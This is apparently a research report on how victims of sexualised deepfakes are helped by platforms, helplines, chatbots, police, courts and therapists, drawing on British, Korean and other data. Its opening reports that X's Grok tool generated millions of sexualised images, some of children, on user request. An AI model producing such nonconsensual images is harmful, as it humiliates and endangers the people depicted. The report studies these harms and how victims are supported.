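Around the end of 2025, X added image editing to its main interface, using Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of the resulting images, suggests that users could ask for an altered picture in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images within days, including 23,000 of children.

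Victims had to complain to the platform whose own tool had made the images. Such a company can be slow to admit that its product is the problem, and after each removal the tool could still make a replacement. Individual requests also cannot keep up with production on this scale. If each report takes five minutes, reporting three million images would take 250,000 hours.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that X had limited some image generation after a public backlash. Restricting the tool addressed the cause more effectively than removing images. X could have done this before any victim complained, whereas an ordinary host can't act until somebody uploads a file.

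The TAKE IT DOWN Act offered limited help. Its removal duty would not take effect for months, and it covers only nudity and sexual acts, so a picture of a woman in a bunny suit or bikini would probably fall outside it, even if the picture humiliated her. Harlan and colleagues add that the Act is unclear about the duties of AI companies that make image tools but do not see themselves as hosts.

Lawmakers have since moved to ban the tools used to make these images. The EU set 2 December 2026 as the start of its ban on AI systems designed to generate such material. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional, so American courts may limit what states can ban. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemned the tools and Grok's role but considered the Minnesota law far too broad.

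### Whether removal improves victims' wellbeing

No study appears to have measured whether victims of sexualised deepfakes feel better after a takedown. The tests described above measure whether an image disappeared and how quickly, and the 2024 audit could not measure wellbeing because its victims were invented.

The closest evidence comes from broader research and is mostly discouraging. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, victims rated each action they had tried as unhelpful more often than helpful. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, found in 2022 that 95 per cent of the people it interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms had responded. However, they were survivors of domestic abuse in general, and the finding does not measure distress.

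Removing an image should help somewhat, because fewer people will see it and the victim regains a little control. Schmidt and colleagues (2023) found that post-traumatic stress was more severe among victims who knew that recordings of their abuse might resurface than among victims whose abuse was not recorded. This finding is not specific to deepfakes, but it suggests that reducing the chance of an image reappearing could matter as much as the first removal. But a victim who spends months searching for copies may see the image far more often than she otherwise would. This could cancel out some of the benefit, particularly if few other people were likely to find the remaining copies.

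Researchers can use the new deadlines to compare fast and slow removal without withholding help from anyone, because some platforms will meet the deadlines and others will miss them. They would need to compare victims with similar images and similar initial distress, and record who searched for the images, because a victim who handed that work to somebody else might benefit more from the same number of removals.

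## Helplines, support centres and chatbots: what their records show

A helpline can take over much of the work of reporting images. The best-documented service for adults is the United Kingdom's Revenge Porn Helpline, which helps residents aged 18 and over. SWGfL, an online safety charity, opened it in February 2015, two months before an offence of sharing private sexual images took effect in England and Wales.

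The helpline's staff dislike the phrase "revenge porn". Papachristou explains in *Revenge Porn Helpline 2024 Report* that perpetrators do not always want revenge and that the word suggests the victim has done something to deserve it. The helpline's name may also put off some deepfake victims, such as a woman targeted by a stranger with no grudge against her.

### From first contact to closure

The phone line is open from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays. According to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, 66 per cent of clients first made contact by email and only 29 per cent by phone.

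If Ruth contacted the helpline, a practitioner would explain the law, how to report her former partner to the police and what that might be like. The practitioner would tell her to keep screenshots, emails and any threatening messages, then report the images to the sites where they appeared. Staff sometimes have better access to platforms than victims do. Bond and Tyrrell (2018), in *The Revenge Porn Helpline*, quote a client who was grateful that the helpline had reached "an actual Facebook employee" to hash the photos. In the year they studied, the helpline had 4,337 contacts about 1,177 cases, or about 3.7 per case.

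Some helpline advice concerns problems that a takedown would not solve. In *'My life is ruined if he puts these pictures online'*, a helpline worker describes a woman whose former partner sent a naked picture of her to her law firm's enquiries address, and it reached every employee. The helpline advised her on how to deal with it at work. She was a senior partner, and the firm supported her and asked people to delete the email. Ruth could get the same advice, but the helpline could not make her manager follow it.

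The worker did not know how that case ended. The helpline does not follow cases through to court, so "with most of our cases, we don't know what happens in the end," the worker said.

The Cyber Helpline's *Jane* describes a similar case at another British service. Staff sent Jane a guide, advised her to go to the police, told her about the Revenge Porn Helpline and suggested an app for storing evidence. The "Outcome" listed is that she felt supported. Feeling supported is a real benefit, but it is close to what a satisfaction form measures.

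### Practical help, with emotional support elsewhere

The Revenge Porn Helpline says on its website that it is "not an emotional support service" and can offer only practical help. In 2025, staff gave 23 per cent of clients details of a mental health service and 14 per cent details of a legal advice service. They also pointed 22.5 per cent to StopNCII, the hash-matching tool that SWGfL runs.

These figures count how often staff passed on a service's details, so a client who never rang the number counts the same as one who began counselling that week. Some people will give up at this stage, particularly if they have to explain the images again to someone new.

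Bond and Tyrrell nevertheless concluded that the helpline was "very effective" at meeting the need for emotional support, although its staff did no counselling. Clients wrote that they had felt alone before they called and that staff were kind. A calm person who knows what to do next can be a great comfort without offering counselling, but a client with post-traumatic stress would still need treatment that the helpline does not provide.

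### The caseload in 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cases (mainly phone and email) | 4,115 | 4,390 |
| Chatbot sessions | 18,160 | 20,396 |
| Cases involving synthetic sexual images | 58 | 63 |
| Images reported for that year's clients | 15,518 | 20,841 |
| Share of these removed when the report was written | 90.9% | Over 94% |
| Images reported for clients from earlier years | 61,213 | 4,165 |

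The helpline recorded 24,786 "reports" in 2025, the most ever, but 82 per cent of these were chatbot sessions. Far fewer people spoke or wrote to a practitioner, and their number grew more slowly.

Synthetic images accounted for about 1.4 per cent of direct cases in both years. Surveys suggest a far higher share; in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, about one in ten victims of image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) reported abuse involving a deepfake video. Mortimer thinks the helpline's figure understates the problem because makers often want approval from their peers, or to produce the "best" content, and their victims never find out. Since so few cases involve synthetic images, almost everything the helpline has learned about removal and distress comes from cases with authentic ones. Neither annual report gives a separate removal rate for synthetic images.

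Men made up 37 per cent of direct clients in 2025, but only 1.1 per cent of the images reported for removal showed men. More than half of the male clients were victims of sextortion, in which the threat may be the only abuse. The removal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the helpline served these men.

The removal rate can also give a misleading picture of women's experience. The report's average of 10.9 images per woman covers all 1,890 female clients. Only about 30 per cent of them had had images shared, so the average for those women was probably closer to 36. A few clients with hundreds of images could therefore determine the overall rate. If 100 clients each had one image online and another client had 900, sites could remove all 900 but only 40 of the rest. The removal rate would be 94 per cent, yet 60 of the 101 clients would still have an image online. The share of clients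 with nothing left online would be a better measure.

The number of images reported for new clients rose by 34 per cent in 2025, but the total, including older cases, fell from about 77,000 to about 25,000. Fewer old images may have resurfaced, or staff may have had less time to look for them, so the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the fall is good or bad news.

Mortimer acknowledges that any image left online causes distress, because the victim cannot know who is viewing or saving it. Many of these images are on overseas sites that refuse to remove them. The helpline campaigned for a way to make them less visible, and the Crime and Policing Act now provides for a national register of confirmed intimate images shared without consent. It also requires companies to hash these images and share the hashes.

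The helpline began recording the effects of the abuse on its clients in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, reports of worsening mental health conditions rose from 111 to 225, while reports of suicidal thoughts fell from 83 to 50 and reports of financial harm fell from 52 to 13. Such large changes in opposite directions may reflect changes in what staff asked or wrote down as much as changes in what clients suffered. The 225 reports represent about 5 per cent of direct clients, whereas a third of the IBSA victims in the ten-country survey reported harm to their mental health, so many helpline clients probably did not mention it. The records do not show whether clients felt better after the helpline had worked on their case.

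Neither annual report states the helpline's budget. Papachristou lists its funding sources as including the Home Office, the Scottish Government, the domain registry Nominet and public donations. The government's *Revenge Porn Helpline Given Further Funding* gives earlier funding figures of £178,000 for the first two years and £80,000 for 2017–18. If the £80,000 was the only income that year, each of the 1,177 cases cost about £68. Even at several times that amount, a case would be cheap compared with a course of therapy, but the helpline's value depends on how much it helps.

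### What the evaluations measured

Bond and Tyrrell, of the University of Suffolk, examined a year of phone logs, email records, website data and policies. They could not interview or survey clients, because the helpline had promised clients that no third party would contact them. Their evidence about how clients felt comes from emails clients had sent to the helpline.

The evaluators judged the helpline "highly successful". They quote warm emails, some of which describe immense relief. One client had been "fighting with all this for years" before the images came down. But people whose images were removed had more reason to send thanks than people whose images stayed up, and the evaluators do not explain how they chose the quotations. They also had no comparison group and did not measure distress. The evaluation is good evidence that some clients valued the service highly, but weak evidence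 of how most of them fared.

*Ten Years of the Revenge Porn Helpline* (Mortimer, Phippen and Bond, 2025) cites a 2019 evaluation of the helpline's pilot year by Bond and Dogaru. Bond knows the helpline's work unusually well through her long association with it, but a team with no connection to the helpline should conduct the next evaluation.

In 2024, the helpline began what Papachristou calls a comprehensive evaluation, due to continue into 2025. No results appear to have been published, and the annual report for 2025 does not mention the evaluation.

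Other researchers have used the helpline's records to study the abuse itself. Huber and Ward (2025), in *Non-consensual intimate image distribution*, examined where images appeared and how they were removed. SWGfL's *Intimate image abuse in adults and under 18s* (2019) summarises a comparison of adults' and children's experiences, based on four months of case notes. The records suit this work because staff note where an image is and who shared it as part of handling the case. They have no similar reason to check on a client's wellbeing months later.

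### South Korea's state-run centre

South Korea's National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response offers a wider range of help. It counsels victims, asks for the images to be deleted and connects them with investigators, lawyers and doctors. Someone in Ruth's position could deal with one organisation instead of three or four.

In 2025, the centre supported 10,637 people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*. It provided about 352,000 services, including 318,020 for deletion. That is an average of about 30 deletion services per person, so the centre's totals mainly measure deletion work and give little information about counselling.

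Synthetic or edited images made up 9.2 per cent of the harms recorded, or 1,616 cases, up 16.8 per cent in a year. The share of victims affected was higher, because the average victim reported 1.7 kinds of harm. It would be about 15 per cent if each case involved a different person.

The British helpline's share was about a tenth of this. One reason is that the Korean centre also serves minors. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 of its clients in 2025 were 19 or younger. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 91.2 per cent of the victims of synthetic or edited images. Age explains only part of the gap, because about 6 per cent of the centre's other clients, nearly all of them older, had also been victims of such images, around four times the British figure. The Korean category also includes images edited without AI,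 and the British one counts only shared images. Korean victims may also be more likely to discover the images, or to know that the centre can help.

Of these victims, 1,581 were women and 35 were men. In the ten-country survey, however, men reported fabricated sexual images more often than women did. Men who took the image as a joke would probably not ask a state centre for help, and others may have been too ashamed to. The centre's figures measure demand for its services, so they do not show how many men are victims.

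The most common harm the centre recorded was fear that images would spread, at 27.7 per cent. Deletion can do little for these clients, because there may be nothing online to delete. Counselling and legal advice may matter more to them, although both make up a small part of the centre's totals.

The centre acknowledges that 28.5 per cent of its takedown requests went unfulfilled in 2025, according to *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung, 2026). If that rate applies to all 318,020 deletion services, about 90,000 requests failed. The British helpline's removal rate of over 94 per cent is not directly comparable, because the helpline counts images and the centre counts requests. About half of the centre's deletion work also concerned sites that it classes as illegal or harmful, which have less reason to cooperate than Instagram does. At least 95.5 per cent of the sites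 whose servers the centre could locate were hosted abroad.

The number of new victims fell by 10.3 per cent in 2025, while the number receiving continued support rose by 26.3 per cent. The Asia Business Daily attributes the rise to images that keep circulating. The rise may also be a sign of good service, if the centre has become better at staying in touch with people.

AI has made part of the work much faster. In an older profile, The Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes*, the head of the deletion team describes getting up at 2 a.m. for an urgent request. She had deleted 18,760 videos in a year. A system at the centre now searches for suspected child sexual exploitation material around the clock, using about 220 keywords, and explains its assessment to a member of staff. If that person approves a report, the system prepares the takedown request. According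 to Jung, the average number of cases each worker processed daily rose from 20.8 in 2025 to 202.1. The system also blurs images by default so staff don't see more than they need to.

Faster processing should get more images reported before they spread, but it cannot make an overseas site respond. The time saved would help victims most if the centre used it for counselling or for calling people whose cases had no recent activity. None of the published figures measures whether clients became less distressed.

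### Other services for adults

Taiwan's Sexual Image Processing Center, another state service, handled 6,966 consultations and 2,478 online complaints in 2025. Staff gave legal information and advice on what to do in 94.3 per cent of the consultations, and told people about StopNCII in 47 per cent. They referred adult cases to social services in only 1.6 per cent. Some of the others may not have needed a referral, but these figures suggest that the centre mainly provides information.

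The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US non-profit that also campaigns for legal reform, runs a national helpline. Because it is independent, it can criticise the government openly, as it did over the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

All these services specialise in intimate images, so they would have done little to help Eric Eiswert, the school principal in the Pikesville case. A victim of a reputational deepfake may do better with a fact-checker such as Mimikama, an Austrian organisation that investigates suspected fakes for German speakers. Fact-checkers can publish a correction for the victim to show an employer, though experiments suggest a correction may repair only part of the damage.

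Victims also have to tell genuine services from commercial ones. In July 2026, the Revenge Porn Helpline warned in *Latest news and media about intimate image abuse* of new services that appear to charge for help with removing intimate images. Frightened victims may pay for help that a public service would provide for free.

### Advice from strangers online

Many victims ask for help on social media instead. Wei, Consolvo and colleagues presented the largest study of this at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They identified more than 100,000 Reddit posts in which people asked relationship and advice communities for help with IBSA, and closely read a sample of 261. Commenters gave technical, emotional and relationship advice. The study covers IBSA in general, mostly authentic images and extortion.

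Reddit has some advantages over a helpline. It is open at night, users don't have to give their names, and some of the people who reply have been victims themselves. A victim who is not ready to speak to a professional can also read old threads without posting.

The quality of the advice depends on who reads the post. In the threads studied by Le and Döring, a man's cousin asked for advice on his behalf about fabricated videos, and some commenters suspected the man of lying. A trained practitioner would have been less likely to add to the pressure on him to prove the videos were fake. Strangers also cannot contact a platform on the victim's behalf, and a detailed post could help the perpetrator recognise the victim.

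Neither study followed the people who posted, so researchers could see those who returned to thank the commenters but may have missed those who found the replies hurtful and deleted their accounts. Moderators could reduce the risk by pinning a link to a specialist helpline, and people could still ask the community for advice.

### Chatbots built for victims

The Revenge Porn Helpline launched its chatbot, Reiya, in February 2022, after finding that about 60 per cent of enquiries arrived outside working hours. Reiya can guide people through the helpline's advice pages at those times, including advice on how to save evidence, and lets them leave contact details so that staff can reply later.

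The chatbot's 20,396 sessions in 2025 are not a count of people helped, because one person can use it several times. Neither annual report explains what counts as a session. In 2024, the most visited advice page was for people outside the UK, whom the helpline's practitioners do not serve. Users often chose several topics. For 2025, Mortimer counts 17,366 enquiries about a person making threats, 15,686 about threats to share images and 14,755 about private images, an average of more than two topics per session. These counts may partly reflect how people clicked through the menus.

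Mortimer credits Reiya with directing people to the best help quickly. To check this, the helpline could record how many users reported an image, contacted a practitioner or left without opening an advice page. It could also ask one question at the end, such as whether the person now knew what to do next. This would show whether the chatbot was directing people to help, though not whether they recovered.

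*An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, the pilot published in August 2026, describes a more ambitious tool that drafts a formal report from the victim's answers. This could spare her from writing a painful account from scratch. But a wrong date or an invented detail could damage her credibility with the police, so she would need to check every line. So far, only experts have evaluated the tool. A trial with victims should measure how many errors they miss and how many of them abandon their report.

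The Korean centre is developing a chatbot that will send vulnerable young people information about support services. This is simpler and less risky than drafting evidence, but it will help only if they then contact a service.

### Following up clients and reaching people who never call

Service records cover only people who ask for help, so they leave out victims who do not know that the images exist, have never heard of the service or are too ashamed to call. A television campaign could double a helpline's caseload without any change in the amount of abuse, and a falling caseload could mean that victims had lost confidence in the helpline. *Improving support for survivors of non-consensual intimate image abuse* explains that the Revenge Porn Helpline has taken part in a survey asking victims what stops them seeking help. Such surveys have to recruit beyond the helpline's own clients to reach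 the people it is missing.

It would be easier to learn what happens to those who do call. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report* draws on the experiences of 127 helpline clients, which suggests that at least some are willing to answer questions. The helpline could ask each client at first contact for permission to follow up. It would also have to ask which phone number or email address was safe, because a message about the abuse could put the client in danger if a violent partner read it. Those who agreed could complete a short validated questionnaire at the start and again three months later.

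To show that the helpline caused any improvement, researchers would also need a comparison group. Practitioners could book a first appointment for a randomly chosen half of the clients who want counselling, while the other half receive a phone number, as they do now. After three months, researchers could compare the two groups' distress and how many in each had started counselling.

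## Police, courts and compensation

Only 4 per cent of people who ask the Revenge Porn Helpline for help also go to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) in *Police work with the Revenge Porn Helpline* (2025). The helpline's manager explains in Forensic Focus' *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL* that most clients want the images removed and to forget that it happened. Others dread showing an intimate image to a stranger, quite possibly a male officer, without knowing who else will see it.

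### Which acts are crimes at the end of 2026

England and Wales extended their law in stages, as Jones describes in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, written for the domestic abuse charity Refuge. Sharing a private sexual photograph to cause distress became an offence in 2015, and threatening to share one became an offence in 2021. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive, and explicitly included altered images. These rules took effect on 31 January 2024. The offence of creating a deepfake took effect on 6 February 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on further offences that target the tools used to make these images. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal laws.

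In the United States, publishing a sexualised deepfake or threatening to do so has been a federal crime since May 2025, but creating one is not. Australia made sharing sexualised deepfakes a federal crime in September 2024, and New South Wales added offences for creating them and threatening to share them in February 2026.

The English offence of sharing intimate images covers an image that shows "or appears to show" the victim. If Ruth's former partner emailed the video to her manager, prosecutors would not have to prove that it was fake, although Ruth may have to prove this at work.

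Some humiliating images still fall outside the law because they are not intimate. On 2 December 2026, the British government asked for evidence on whether the law should go further, for instance when someone uses AI to alter a woman's picture and posts it with degrading comments. The call for evidence will last eight weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

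The EU directive on violence against women also requires member states to provide specialist services that can help victims document online abuse and explain how to get material removed. Member states must also assess what protection a victim needs and restrict questions about her sexual history in court. They have until June 2027 to put these duties into national law, so many victims cannot yet rely on them.

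### Who reports, and the missing Crest survey

Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, carried out two surveys for British police in 2025, one on public attitudes and one for victims.

Crest Advisory's victim survey could have filled a large gap in the evidence, but its results do not appear among the project's publications. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, by Crest Advisory, lists those publications as the attitudes survey and a review of existing evidence. The victim survey was open until 9 May to adults who had had a sexualised deepfake of them made or shared, according to Revenge Porn Helpline's *Have you been Affected by Sexual/Intimate Deepfakes*. Crest Advisory asked them about the effects of the abuse, their decision whether to report it, and the support they received. It planned to use the answers, along with interviews, to write guidance for police forces, and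 to report to its commissioners in June 2025.

Of the 1,700 respondents to the attitudes survey, 7 per cent said they had been depicted in a sexualised deepfake, and 51 per cent of those had told the police, LBC reported. Those who did not report it most often said this was because they were embarrassed or doubted that anyone would take the offence seriously.

That reporting rate is far above the helpline's 4 per cent, but the true rate for deepfake victims is unknown. The higher figure rests on only about 120 people. Crest calls the sample representative in its press material, but a note on the same survey, published by the regulator Ofcom, says the study's design makes it "not appropriate to generalise the results" to the wider population. The helpline figure is also uncertain, because some clients may have gone to the police later and NPCC does not explain whether the 4 per cent includes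 people who only used the chatbot.

Victims have some reason to worry about how others will react. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) found that 92 per cent of respondents considered sexual deepfakes harmful, but most thought other crimes, such as the theft of a phone, did more harm. Only 14 per cent knew the law on deepfakes in April 2025, before Parliament made creating them a crime.

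### Reporting online in England and Wales

Since February 2026, victims in England and Wales have been able to report this abuse through a dedicated online police service. According to NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026), the service offers a reporting form, advice on preserving evidence, removing images and preventing further uploads, and a link to the helpline's support. Ruth could therefore report her former partner without describing the video aloud to a call handler, and start trying to get it removed at the same time.

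The service lowers the barrier to reporting, but an officer still has to investigate. The NPCC has published no figures on how many people have used it, how many of their reports led to a charge or whether users found it easier than phoning. If the number of investigators stayed the same, a rise in reports would bring more cases to the police but leave each investigator with more to handle.

### Where cases stop

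Refuge asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales for their records from July 2021 to February 2026. The table shows what happened to the offences recorded by the 25 forces that gave a breakdown.

| Result | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect charged or summoned to court | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Suspect identified, but the victim did not support further action | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Suspect identified and victim supportive, but the evidence fell short | 5,417 | 24.7% |
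| All other results, which would include unknown suspects and open cases | 8,593 | 39.2% |

Most of these cases involve abuse with authentic images. Police recorded synthetic and authentic images together, so nobody can calculate a charge rate for deepfakes. The figures also don't include convictions, only the stages up to charge.

**Police uncertainty about the law.** Some complaints fail when victims first go to the police. Officers told some women supported by Refuge to come back once their intimate images had been shared, although threatening to share them was already a crime. Officers can make more mistakes with deepfakes because the rules on creating them are so new. Clients also tell Mortimer that officers and call handlers are unsure what the law says.

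Police had a named suspect in at least 61 per cent of the recorded offences, which is unsurprising given that many perpetrators are former partners. Perpetrators who use anonymous accounts are harder to identify. The British broadcaster Narinder Kaur has said that more than 20 sexualised deepfakes of her circulated on X although she went to the police repeatedly, according to Tech Times UK's *I Felt Utterly Degraded* (2026).

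**Lost evidence.** A victim often has no copy of the image, so the best evidence is on the suspect's phone or computer. In a deepfake case, that device may also hold the original photograph and a record of the software he used. Refuge reports that some forces, instead of seizing the suspect's device, have invited him to a voluntary interview, which gives him time to delete files, or have taken the victim's phone.

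The most common known reason for cases to end is that the victim withdraws. Based on what Refuge's clients say, Jones suggests victim-blaming, poor communication and fear of retaliation as causes. But the police category also includes victims who never wanted a prosecution, perhaps because they only wanted a record of the abuse or because the images had already come down. Police forces can't know how many withdrawals they could have prevented unless they ask victims why they withdrew.

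Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025. Charges barely changed (236 and 233), so the charge rate fell from 5.8 to 4.5 per cent. Some of the later cases may still have been open when forces replied, and better recording of threats may have added cases to the later total.

Charge rates varied widely between forces. Cheshire charged a suspect in 10.4 per cent of cases and Dyfed-Powys in 0.9 per cent, or one case out of 112. Even in Cheshire, nearly nine in ten cases ended without a charge. If all 25 forces had matched Cheshire's rate, they would have brought about 2,270 charges instead of 1,047. Cheshire may investigate better, or it may record fewer of the complaints that are hardest to prove.

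### What victims say about the police

On 7 October 2026, the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a police super-complaint, a formal complaint about a problem across policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* draws on testimony from more than 100 victims of image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) and records from 39 forces. The charge rate in those forces in 2025 was again 4.5 per cent.

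In the campaigners' short survey, 44 per cent of victims had not gone to the police. Among those who had, 65 per cent described problems with how officers gathered evidence, and only 15 per cent said police had taken steps to get the images removed. Forty-eight per cent would not report such abuse again. Some of the 23 people who gave detailed accounts had to ask friends or relatives to download and screenshot the images because officers had not done it. One woman, identified by the pseudonym Juliet, said police involvement had "intensified my distress and left me feeling powerless".

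People with a grievance are more likely to answer a campaign's call for testimony, so 48 per cent is probably too high for victims in general. The detailed accounts are more useful for showing how the harm happens. For example, an investigation exposes a victim further when she has to show her brother the images so that he can save them for the police.

The campaigners also compare the 569 charges brought in 2025/26 with the almost 25,000 reports the helpline received in 2025. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of those reports were chatbot sessions. It is fairer to compare charges with the number of offences that police recorded, but the charge rate is still poor on that measure.

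Senior police officers accept that the problem is serious. *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), from the national policing centre for these crimes (NCVPP), lists image-based abuse as one of five critical threats.

### South Korea's deepfake figures

South Korean police count deepfakes separately. From January to late September 2024, they received 812 reports of deepfake sex crimes and apprehended 387 suspects, 80 per cent of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). Almost half of the reports came in the last month of that period, after police announced a crackdown. Many of those victims had presumably been targeted earlier and came forward when they thought somebody would act.

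A longer crackdown followed from November 2024 to October 2025. The Korea Herald reports that police solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported cybersex crimes, booked 3,557 suspects and took 221 of them into custody. Deepfakes accounted for 1,553 cases. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, describes these as 35.2 per cent of the crimes police "detected", but 1,553 is 35.2 per cent of the crimes reported, so it is unclear how many of the deepfake cases police solved.

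Korea's overall "solved" rate of 77 per cent and England's rate of 4.8 per cent measure different things. "Solved" probably means that police identified a suspect, which forces in England and Wales did in at least 61 per cent of cases. Korean police may still be more successful, but by a smaller margin than the gap between the first two rates.

Foreign companies are a major obstacle to police investigations. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to overseas messaging services and platforms and got answers to 58 per cent. In 2023 the Council of Europe invited South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cross-border cybercrime investigations, and police want the country to accept.

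*Deepfake Sexual Offences in Korean Court Judgments* (유, 2025) reports that convictions for deepfake offences have been rising in Korean courts. Sentences vary. In September 2026, a court sentenced a graduate student to 18 months in prison, 40 hours of treatment and a five-year ban from certain jobs for making 1,141 sexualised deepfakes of seven colleagues from his laboratory (Seoul Shinmun, *대학원 연구실 동료들 얼굴로 딥페이크 성 착취물 1141개 만든 중국인 유학생*, 2026). The main perpetrator in a case with dozens of victims, including graduates of Seoul National University, received ten years in prison at his first trial, and the victims' representatives welcomed the ruling as "a wake-up call" (The Korea Times, *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years*, 2024).

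Money and persistence also help in pursuing offenders. *SM Entertainment Says 12 Deepfake Offenders Got Prison Terms* (Kang, 2026) describes how a large entertainment company pursued people who had targeted its singers. A company can pay staff to collect evidence and lawyers to follow up with the police, while most victims have to do both themselves.

### Anonymity and the showing of images

Victims of the newer English offences have lifelong anonymity, so nobody may publish their names or other identifying details. The 2015 offence did not give victims this protection. In South Korea, officials who work on a sex crime may not reveal the victim's name, school, job, appearance or private life. The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) quoted this rule in a case involving fabricated images.

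Anonymity limits what the public can read, but the officers, lawyers, and magistrates or jurors who deal with the case can still see the images. Some of Refuge's clients regard each extra viewer as a further violation. In a small town, people may also work out who the victim is from the defendant's name.

British police have been exploring whether hashing could reduce the number of people who see a victim's images. Investigators and prosecutors would work from a description of the image and its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, and the victim could avoid having the image shown in court. This would work well to prove that the file on a suspect's phone is the one he posted. But nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether a picture is intimate or whom it depicts, so at least one person would still have to look at it, and the defence might challenge the description.

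Mortimer has had several reports of police returning devices to convicted offenders with the intimate images still on them. Courts can order offenders to give up their devices, but Mortimer says they do not use that power. Without such an order, victims are left with the fear they had before they reported.

### Damages, injunctions and penalties

A civil claim does not depend on a police investigation, and the claimant need only prove her case on the balance of probabilities. In England, a victim can bring a claim under privacy, harassment or data protection law. She can ask for damages and an injunction ordering the perpetrator to delete the images and not share them again. Breaking an injunction can lead to prison.

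Compensation can be substantial. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), the High Court in London ordered a man to pay £97,041 to a former partner for secretly filming her naked and posting the images on a pornographic website. The images were real, so the case is only a rough guide to what a court might award over a deepfake.

In September 2025, in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo*, Australia's Federal Court ordered a man to pay a civil penalty of A$343,500 for posting sexualised deepfakes of prominent Australian women. The online safety regulator brought the case and bore the cost and the risk of losing. Civil penalties go to the government, so the women did not receive the money. This route suits a victim who mainly wants the perpetrator stopped and punished, but it does not cover her therapy or lost wages.

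In the United States, the DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexualised deepfakes a clear federal right to sue, with damages of $150,000, or $250,000 where the abuse is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House of Representatives also had to approve it. Without the Act, victims have to rely on state laws or on the 2022 federal right to sue, whose application to deepfakes is uncertain.

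Few individuals can afford to sue. Legal aid in England rarely covers such damages claims, and a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will want a defendant with money. Suppose a victim spends £30,000 suing a former partner who has savings of £5,000. Even if she wins £97,000, she could end up £25,000 poorer because she may be able to collect only his savings. After a conviction, a criminal court can order the offender to compensate the victim, at no cost to her and without a separate claim. The End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the British government's call for evidence and wants the government to give victims more ways to seek civil redress.

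A victim cannot get damages if nobody can identify the maker. But English courts can grant an injunction against "persons unknown" and order a platform to hand over account details, and American courts have similar procedures. The victim can then show the injunction to platforms and search engines. Each step costs money, though, and the account details may lead only to a false name or a country where the order has no force.

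### Whether legal recognition helps victims recover

Campaigners and lawyers often argue, reasonably, that legal recognition helps victims to heal. In the ten-country survey, a fifth of the victims who had made a formal report wanted recognition of what had happened to them. A deepfake victim can also use a guilty verdict to show an employer that a court has accepted her account.

There is better evidence that the process can harm victims. Juliet's account is one example, and Refuge's clients describe officers telling them they should not have shared the images. That criticism would not apply to someone who never took an intimate photograph, though an officer could still ask why her pictures were online. Rape Crisis says long waits for investigations and trials make reporting "increasingly difficult and re-traumatising", but its evidence concerns rape and other sexual offences.

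It is still unknown whether a charge, a conviction or an award of damages improves the wellbeing of someone depicted in a deepfake. Neither Refuge nor the campaigners measured victims' distress both before they reported and after the result. To find out, researchers could follow everyone who reports, including those who withdraw, and account for the fact that victims who obtain a conviction probably had clearer evidence from the start.

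About 95 per cent of recorded offences end without a charge, so convictions can currently help only a few victims, even if they help those victims a great deal. How officers treat the other victims may therefore matter more to recovery overall. Whether or not a case reaches court, an officer can take the complaint seriously, save the evidence so that the victim need not look at it again, and put her in touch with the helpline that day. None of the 23 people who gave the campaigners detailed accounts had received appropriate referrals to support.

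## Psychological treatment and recovery

A helpline or police officer can refer a deepfake victim to a therapist, but there seems to be no research on which therapy helps. A PubMed search found no studies that treated deepfake victims, and a second search found no treatment trials with any victims of image-based sexual abuse (IBSA). Neither search covered trial registries or Korean journals, so relevant studies may well exist.

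The study closest to this topic, *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology*, used deepfakes in therapy. Women with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after sexual violence had a 90-minute video call with a deepfake of the perpetrator. A psychologist in another room played the perpetrator, and software moved the deepfake's face to match the psychologist's speech. This therapy might distress someone like Ruth, whose former partner used the same kind of software against her.

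Therapists who treat deepfake victims therefore have to rely on research into other traumas, mainly sexual assault.

### How the main therapies work

A victim with PTSD is most likely to be offered trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR). People with PTSD have intrusive memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of what happened, and often sleep badly.

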